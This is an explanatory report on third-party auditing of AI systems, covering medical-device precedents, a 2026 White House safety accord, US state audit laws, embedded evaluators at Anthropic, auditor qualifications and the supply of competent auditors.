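- **The EU's Court of Justice, 2017.** In a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, the court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. A notified body did have to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the conditions for damages to national law.
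- **Germany's Federal Court of Justice, 2017 and 2020.** The court dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017. In a later case, it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, because the rules on its work exist partly to protect them.
- **The Paris Court of Appeal, 2021.** After conflicting decisions by other French courts, it found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The EU has since tightened its medical device law, which now requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. An AI company could do the equivalent of hiding the silicone by showing the auditor a different model from the one on sale. A surprise visit would help only if the auditor could examine the live system.

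### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

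1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

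The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to put minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. A company can therefore choose its auditor before it has finished the standards for the controls that the auditor will examine. No deadline applies to the audit itself.

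Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a serious gap because it does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to test only some of them and issue a favourable report. Desai's point about the accord is correct, although she runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and certified Anthropic's management system, and stricter rules on qualifications could bring her firm work.

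Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of methods and conflicts, and independent reviews of auditors' work. These would make a bad audit easier to spot, but clients would still choose and pay their auditors, an arrangement that firms like Schellman depend on.

### Illinois, California and Virginia

Three American states passed laws on outside AI audits in 2026, but only Illinois requires developers to have one. It was the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, a developer of frontier models that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The developer must also write, publish and update its own framework for managing catastrophic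 risks, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*.

California is creating a register of AI auditors and will prohibit anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. A state agency will also convene working groups to set standards for "independent verification organisations", a term American legislators often use for outside assessors. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing them. Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. The coalition commented on the Illinois bill and testified on the Californian ones, so its account comes from a supporter.

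| | Who may audit | Who chooses | What is disclosed | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An independent auditor or evaluator | The developer | Reports to a board committee | The meaning of independence, qualifications and when the audit must end |
| Illinois | An independent third party | The developer | Results, under the Act's publication rules | How much risk a developer's own framework may accept |
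| California | Registered auditors | The client | Which auditors are registered | Standards, which working groups will develop |
| Virginia | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | The whole licensing system |

Illinois comes closest to a working system, but it still lets the developer hire the auditor, which preserves the basic conflict of interest. The penalties are also low, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AVERI estimates that even a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more. A developer's first fine for skipping the audit might therefore be no more than the price of a thorough one, although the bad publicity could cost far more.

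OpenAI has endorsed the framework that Illinois shares with California and New York as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. That shared framework consists of transparency and safety reporting and does not include the audit, which Illinois added.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic has gone further than the accord by inviting evaluators to work inside the company. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

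Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture employees (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They argued that an embedded evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, do other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on the findings. They also wanted developers to:

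- host several evaluators with different expertise and let them disagree publicly;
- give them the same access as senior staff who do comparable work;
- let them speak directly to the board and publish their findings, with only brief and narrowly limited redactions;
- protect them from retaliatory lawsuits and from losing their funding after an unflattering report.

Accenture clearly fails the condition on other business, but whether it depends on Anthropic is less clear. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But a damaging report could hurt Faculty, the Accenture business leading the evaluation, and the group that sells services built on Claude, both of which are much smaller than Accenture as a whole.

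Anthropic replies that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. It is paying Accenture directly but would prefer pooled or government money. This is a fair answer about the fee, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator should also be a major customer.

Anthropic's next choice raises fewer doubts. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving a team from the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people at Anthropic and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access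 to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If it does, readers need to know how much is missing and why.

The letter's signatories have interests too. Many work for organisations, including METR, that evaluate AI and would gain work if developers accepted the letter's conditions. Another signatory co-founded AIUC, which sells insurance to companies whose agents it certifies. The letter concerns frontier developers, but applying its ban on other business to AIUC would rule out AIUC's business model.

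### What the remedies would cost

The Center for Democracy and Technology considers eight factors necessary for effective outside assessment. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), it warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a developer might answer a lawsuit with a favourable report from an auditor it had picked and whose scope it had negotiated. On this view, simply requiring more audits could make matters worse.

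The most direct remedy is for a regulator to assign the auditor and pay it from a pool. Both measures are needed, because if companies paid into a pool but each still chose its auditor, the auditor would have to please the company to get the work. A levy could also spread the cost more fairly. A $1 million audit costs 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but only 0.002 per cent for one that earns $50 billion.

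Developers could reasonably object to letting auditors they don't know examine valuable models. A regulator would have to vet the auditors' security and match their skills to the work, since a specialist in hiring bias may know nothing about pathogens. Doing this takes expert staff. A regulator under political pressure could also assign a lenient auditor as easily as a company could choose one.

A ban on selling advice to audit clients is easier to administer. The AI Act already forbids notified bodies from doing consultancy that could compromise their independence. But such a ban excludes people who have worked closely with a developer, and they often understand its models best. A waiting period, like ISO's two years, is a compromise, though two years is a long time in AI.

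Rotating auditors brings in someone with no past approvals to defend, and an auditor may be more careful if a successor will read its files. But every new team has to learn the developer's systems. US rules for listed companies require the lead audit partner to change every five years, while the EU generally requires companies to change the whole firm after ten. Few organisations can assess frontier models, so it would be easier to rotate the people than the firms.

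Liability makes careless auditors pay for some of the harm they fail to prevent. In the PIP case, the Paris court did not find negligence until 11 years after the fraud came to light. Heavy liability could also drive out small non-profits or encourage auditors to agree to narrower scopes. Limiting liability to negligence would reduce these problems, as would requiring insurance, which the AI Act does for notified bodies. Such liability is compatible with the open letter's call for legal protection, which concerns lawsuits by developers who dislike a finding, whereas PIP's victims sued because the certifier had found nothing.

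Public oversight lets clients keep choosing their auditors but makes that choice less dangerous. After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and is funded by fees on those companies and on brokers. California's register could lead to something similar for AI, although registration alone is little evidence of the quality of an auditor's work.

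An overseer could also use back-checks like Gujarat's. If ten developers submit audits in Illinois in 2028, a second team could repeat the most important tests in two of them, chosen at random after the auditors have reported. Every auditor would have to work as though its audit might be chosen. The state would need legal power to give the second team access to the models, and money to pay it.

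## Auditor competence and the supply of auditors

Illinois could have a second team repeat an audit only if enough people knew how to do one. An AI audit draws on knowledge from several professions, and a client has few reliable ways to tell which auditors have it.

### Four kinds of knowledge

To find the faults in the Danish company's hiring program, and to judge how serious they are, auditors would need to know about:

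- **Machine learning and testing.** Someone has to realise that the program learned from recruiters' old decisions, write pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break, and calculate how many pairs it takes to tell a real penalty from chance.
- **The field of use.** A recruiter could explain that career breaks often follow parental leave or illness, and which jobs really call for recent experience.
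- **The law.** A lawyer would know that penalising career breaks may amount to indirect sex discrimination, and that New York requires impact ratios by sex and race.
- **Audit method.** An auditor has to draw a sample that the company did not choose, keep records that someone else can check, and recognise when the evidence is too thin for a conclusion.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology interviewed 15 practitioners and experts in the field. Most agreed that the core skills are technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management, but thought it unlikely that one person would have deep expertise in all three. Each normally takes years to learn, in a different profession. Technical knowledge also goes out of date. One interviewee described the methods for evaluating AI agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

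The interviewees therefore preferred teams of specialists to generalists. But specialists can still miss a problem if they don't consult each other. Suppose the lawyer on the hiring audit asks whether the program disadvantages women. The data scientist finds an acceptable impact ratio and reports no concern. Nobody asks the recruiter, who could have suggested testing how the program treats career breaks. A team also costs more than one auditor, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that assurance firms may feel pressed to hire more people than they can support.

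### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires

ISO/IEC 42006 has the most detailed published requirements for AI auditors. It applies to certification bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists it among the conditions for accreditation. ISO included specific criteria for staff because the market was new, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

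The checklist from NABCB reproduces these criteria. Each auditor must have:

- education or professional training equivalent to a university level;
- at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the past five years under a more experienced auditor.

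The supervised audits can concern quality or information security, so a person can qualify without having helped to audit a company's management of AI. Every auditor must understand basic AI concepts, but knowledge of more specialised topics, such as bias, impact assessment and machine-learning methods, can be spread across the team. NABCB's checklist notes that one person may not have all the necessary skills.

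ISO lets each certification body decide how deep its auditors' knowledge must be, and sets no exam. One body might give candidates a flawed test of an AI system for bias and ask them to find the mistake, while another might only ask them to define bias.

The leader of an audit team needs supervised experience with someone who has already conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Hardly anyone met that requirement when ISO published the rules in 2025, so for up to two years after 2025, three information-security audits can replace the three AI audits. This is a sensible way to start a new profession, because the audit method is much the same. But a team leader who has spent a career in information security may not know which questions to ask about an AI model.

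### Certificates for individuals

IEEE offers a professional certificate to people with at least one year's experience of using AI at work. Candidates take a course, which IEEE markets as lasting 3.5 days, or study alone, then sit an exam. A non-member who studies alone pays $799 for the course and $649 for the exam and certificate, $1,448 in total. An IEEE member pays $1,198. A second attempt at the exam costs $299. Holders must renew the certificate after three years.

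The certificate is evidence that someone has learned IEEE's criteria and methods. IEEE also aims it at lawyers, insurers, human-resources staff and legislators, most of whom will never assess a product. Holders who want to become lead assessors must take further training.

Under IEEE's earlier route, trainees took a four- to five-day course, could sit an exam, and then submitted a "Case for Competence". IEEE authorised them as assessors only after that case had been evaluated. The steps IEEE now publishes for the professional certificate include no such evaluation, so the certificate alone is weaker evidence that its holder can assess a product.

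In 2025, ISACA, an international association for IT auditors and security specialists, launched its Advanced in AI Audit credential for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification, such as its own Certified Information Systems Auditor. Candidates take a multiple-choice exam on AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques. The earlier qualification gives some assurance that a holder can audit, but a multiple-choice exam cannot establish whether that person could design a good test for the hiring program.

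Some training companies certify individual auditors for ISO/IEC 42001. TRECCERT describes itself as the first organisation with ANAB accreditation to do so. The accreditation covers how TRECCERT tests and certifies people, not how well those people later audit.

| Route | Experience required | Training and test | Check on later audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under ISO/IEC 42006 | Four years in IT or data protection, one related to AI, and supervised audits | At least 24 hours of training, with no standard exam | The certification body reviews reports and observes auditors |
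| IEEE professional certificate | One year of using AI at work | Course or self-study, then an exam | None as part of the certificate |
| ISACA's AI audit credential | An existing audit qualification | Multiple-choice exam | No routine review |
| California's register | Working groups have yet to set standards | Not yet set | Not yet set |

None of these is a general licence to audit AI, comparable to a doctor's licence to practise. New York requires its bias auditors to be independent but not to hold any qualification.

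### Who checks the finished work

A certification body must observe a new auditor at work before relying on their judgement. After that, NABCB's checklist requires the body to combine periodic observation with reviews of audit reports and feedback from clients or the market. Clients can report an auditor who was rude or unprepared, but they have little reason to complain about one who missed a fault.

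Experience with company accounts suggests that even demanding qualifications do not guarantee sound audits. American auditors of listed companies need a professional licence, yet in 46 per cent of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspected in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately selects many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Clients and investors would have known about few of these failures without the inspections, and no public body inspects AI audits in the same way.

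### Whether two auditors would agree

Two competent auditors applying clear criteria should usually reach the same verdict on the same AI system. No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving one system to several certification bodies.

The available evidence is indirect. Some people familiar with the work told the Ada Lovelace Institute that, in their opinion, ISO/IEC 42001 was too vague for consistent use and two auditors in the same industry might interpret it differently. One said that a company could satisfy certain criteria by doing "the littlest amount" or an enormous amount.

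In New York City, the city's staff found one problem among 32 companies that had published bias audits, while the State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. The city's reviewers had not followed their own workbook, so the difference may be due more to care than to expertise.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Less experienced and less trained teams reported fewer violations, as did teams whose members had audited the factory before. The same factory could therefore receive a better report because of who audited it. AI auditors may differ even more, because an unfair ranking is harder to recognise than a blocked fire exit.

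Researchers who measure agreement between AI auditors will have to allow for chance. Suppose two auditors examine the same 100 systems:

| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A passes** | 85 | 6 |
| **Auditor A fails** | 6 | 3 |

When two auditors each pass 91 of the same 100 systems and agree on 88, chance could explain most of their agreement. Two auditors who each passed 91 per cent of systems at random would agree on about 84 (0.91² + 0.09² = 0.836). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The auditors agree on only three of the 15 systems that at least one of them fails.

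To check the work of medical laboratories, an organiser sends many of them the same blood sample and compares the results. Someone could test certification bodies the same way, by giving ten of them a copy of a hiring program with two known faults. The results would show which bodies found the faults as well as how often they agreed. Measuring agreement alone would not be enough, since all ten could agree on a wrong answer.

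### How many auditors there are

Nobody publishes a worldwide count of competent AI auditors. The available figures count certificates, organisations or employees:

- **IEEE:** Its registry of certified professionals has about 240 entries, some of them duplicates, compared with about 200 in an earlier IEEE registry. Only about 20 people had a further assessor or skills status in either version. IEEE also has a separate list of about 300 authorised assessors, and people may appear on both.
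- **ISO/IEC 42001:** ANAB opened its accreditation programme in January 2024. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems* later reported that 15 certification bodies had applied.
- **The British market:** DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's technology ministry, estimated that more than 524 companies operated in the market in 2024 and that the sector employed about 12,500 people. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported that only around 80 companies in Britain specialised in AI assurance.

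The British total is a poor measure of how many people can audit. It covers companies that sell tools as well as services, and DSIT says third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

The number of certification bodies accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 is growing. DEKRA's *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) announced the company's accreditation by ANAB in November 2025. ANAB also accredited DQS (2026) by February, BSI (2026) by March, Aprio in April and ControlCase in August. But the number of accredited bodies doesn't measure the number of auditors. Adding up national lists would also count BSI three times, because it holds Dutch and British accreditation as well.

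The rules on audit time give a better idea of how many people the work could require. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives the number of auditor-days under ISO/IEC 42006:

| People in AI-related work | AI producer | AI developer or provider | AI user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
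| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |

Suppose that about 9,700 organisations, a tenth of the number that hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, wanted an ISO/IEC 42001 audit in the same year. At an average of eight auditor-days each, the audits would take 77,600 auditor-days. If each auditor spent 120 days a year on this work, certification bodies would need about 650 auditors. Surveillance audits would add to the work in later years.

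ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits certification bodies from outsourcing ISO/IEC 42001 audits to other companies. A busy certification body can hire individual outside auditors, but several bodies may be competing for the same people.

### Britain's plan for a profession

In its September 2025 roadmap, DSIT identified four barriers to a trustworthy market:

- **Quality:** Buyers cannot easily judge assurance services. Certificates for AI assurance skills existed, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, issued them. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.
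- **Skills:** Firms struggled to find people with the right combination of knowledge, and it was unclear exactly what that combination should be.
- **Access to information:** Companies were reluctant to give auditors training data, models or records.
- **Innovation:** Assurance firms often knew too little about how developers built new systems to design good tests for them.

Research for DSIT with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance providers mostly trained auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive or had little practical use. It also found that auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance.

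DSIT considered three ways to improve quality. The first was to certify or register individual professionals. Certification would follow training in a subject, while registration would check a person's existing skills and experience against a professional standard. This could help customers identify qualified people and give newcomers a route into the work, but it depends on good training, which hardly exists yet.

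Another option was to certify the processes that assurance firms use, such as a method for auditing bias. This could make audits more consistent, but DSIT worried about the cost to small firms and the difficulty of certifying bespoke work. DSIT cited a survey which found that certifying cybersecurity products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average. A certified method might also be hard to update, and could give a false impression that experts agreed on it.

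DSIT's remaining option was to have UKAS accredit assurance firms. Accreditation gives customers evidence about the whole firm, but few suitable standards existed and the firms' services varied widely. UKAS was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The roadmap did not cover certifying AI products.

DSIT chose professionalisation as the most promising option in the near term, but warned that it might be too early to create a regulated body and professional standard. The choice is defensible because someone who understands sampling and statistics can adapt to a new kind of model more easily than a firm can change a certified procedure. However, a skills framework arguably also requires agreement on good practice, which DSIT thought was missing for certified processes, and a qualification provides little information about any particular audit.

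In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT. Its members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. According to BCS's *AI assurance*, the consortium should produce the following in its first year:

- a framework of skills and competencies;
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration;
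- requirements on the information auditors need;
- recommendations on data standards and international recognition;
- recommendations on how to expand the profession.

By autumn, work had begun on the skills framework, the code and the information requirements, according to *One year on* by the trade association techUK. techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group, so it is reporting as a participant.

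Several members stand to gain from the profession they are designing. BSI sells AI audits, and BCS could run the register. Similarly, many people interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that their own organisation was best placed to certify auditors. Competing certifiers could easily leave clients unable to tell a demanding qualification from one that "just look[s] nice", as one interviewee put it.

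A voluntary register would help only if clients asked for registered auditors and the registrar removed incompetent ones. Even then, a removed auditor could keep selling audits unless the law required registration. Two interviewees suggested that regulators should act against people who violate professional norms.

### The medical-device bottleneck

The EU's medical-device rules show what can happen when the law requires more assessments than the available bodies can do. The EU tightened these rules in 2017, partly in response to the PIP scandal. Manufacturers had to get new certificates for devices already on the market, and every notified body had to apply for a new designation. Only 20 had one when the new rules took effect in May 2021.

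In January 2023 the European Commission proposed extending the deadlines and published figures on the backlog. By then 36 bodies had been designated. They had received 8,120 applications by October 2022 but issued only 1,990 certificates, and a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. At their current pace, the bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new ones by May 2024.

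Hospitals could therefore have lost access to devices they had used safely for years. The EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, for manufacturers that met certain conditions. The problem arose partly from a lack of assessors, because the EU had raised the standard for assessors and the demand for their work at the same time. Many manufacturers had also applied late or sent incomplete files.

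AI developers in the EU are less likely to face a queue of this size, because the AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. The exceptions include AI in medical devices, which will add to the work of some of the same notified bodies. A government that wants to require outside audits more widely could start with a few of the riskiest uses and add others once enough auditors are available. It should also publish the criteria well before the deadline, so that auditors can train on them.

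### Faster training and automated audits

Short courses are the quickest way to increase the number of people with certificates. In its *ISO 42001 Auditor Roadmap*, GSDC promises to prepare candidates in four to eight weeks of part-time study. The exam lasts 60 to 90 minutes and the pass mark is 65 per cent. GSDC calls experience of internal audits "a bonus, not mandatory". It advertised the certification at half price for a limited time.

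Such a course may teach the standard well, but clients may treat its certificate as proof that the holder can audit. An accredited certification body could not rely on the certificate alone, because ISO/IEC 42006 also requires years of work experience and supervised audits. But the holder could still sell unaccredited audits to clients who don't know how they differ from accredited ones.

Supervised practice produces auditors more slowly than exams do. If 100 experienced auditors each trained one newcomer a year, and every newcomer could train someone else the following year, there would be 800 auditors after three years. Real growth would be slower, because some auditors would leave and some trainees would need more than a year to learn. Paying experienced auditors to supervise trainees would probably improve quality more than subsidising another exam.

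Regulators also have to decide how strict the requirements for audit firms should be. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, points out that overly strict requirements could keep out new firms that might bring better techniques. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends separate qualifications for different kinds of work, which could let a small firm qualify to test hiring tools without having to show that it can also assess medical software.

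Automated tools can save scarce auditors a great deal of time. For example, a program could generate 10,000 pairs of CVs overnight, with one detail changed in each pair, and list the changes that affected the score. An auditor could then investigate a finding, such as a penalty for career breaks, without first spending a week writing CVs. The accreditation body UKAS is part of an international consortium studying the use of AI in conformity assessment.

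Someone still has to decide whether an auditing tool measures the right thing. Before relying on one, an auditor could run it on systems with known faults and count the faults it misses.
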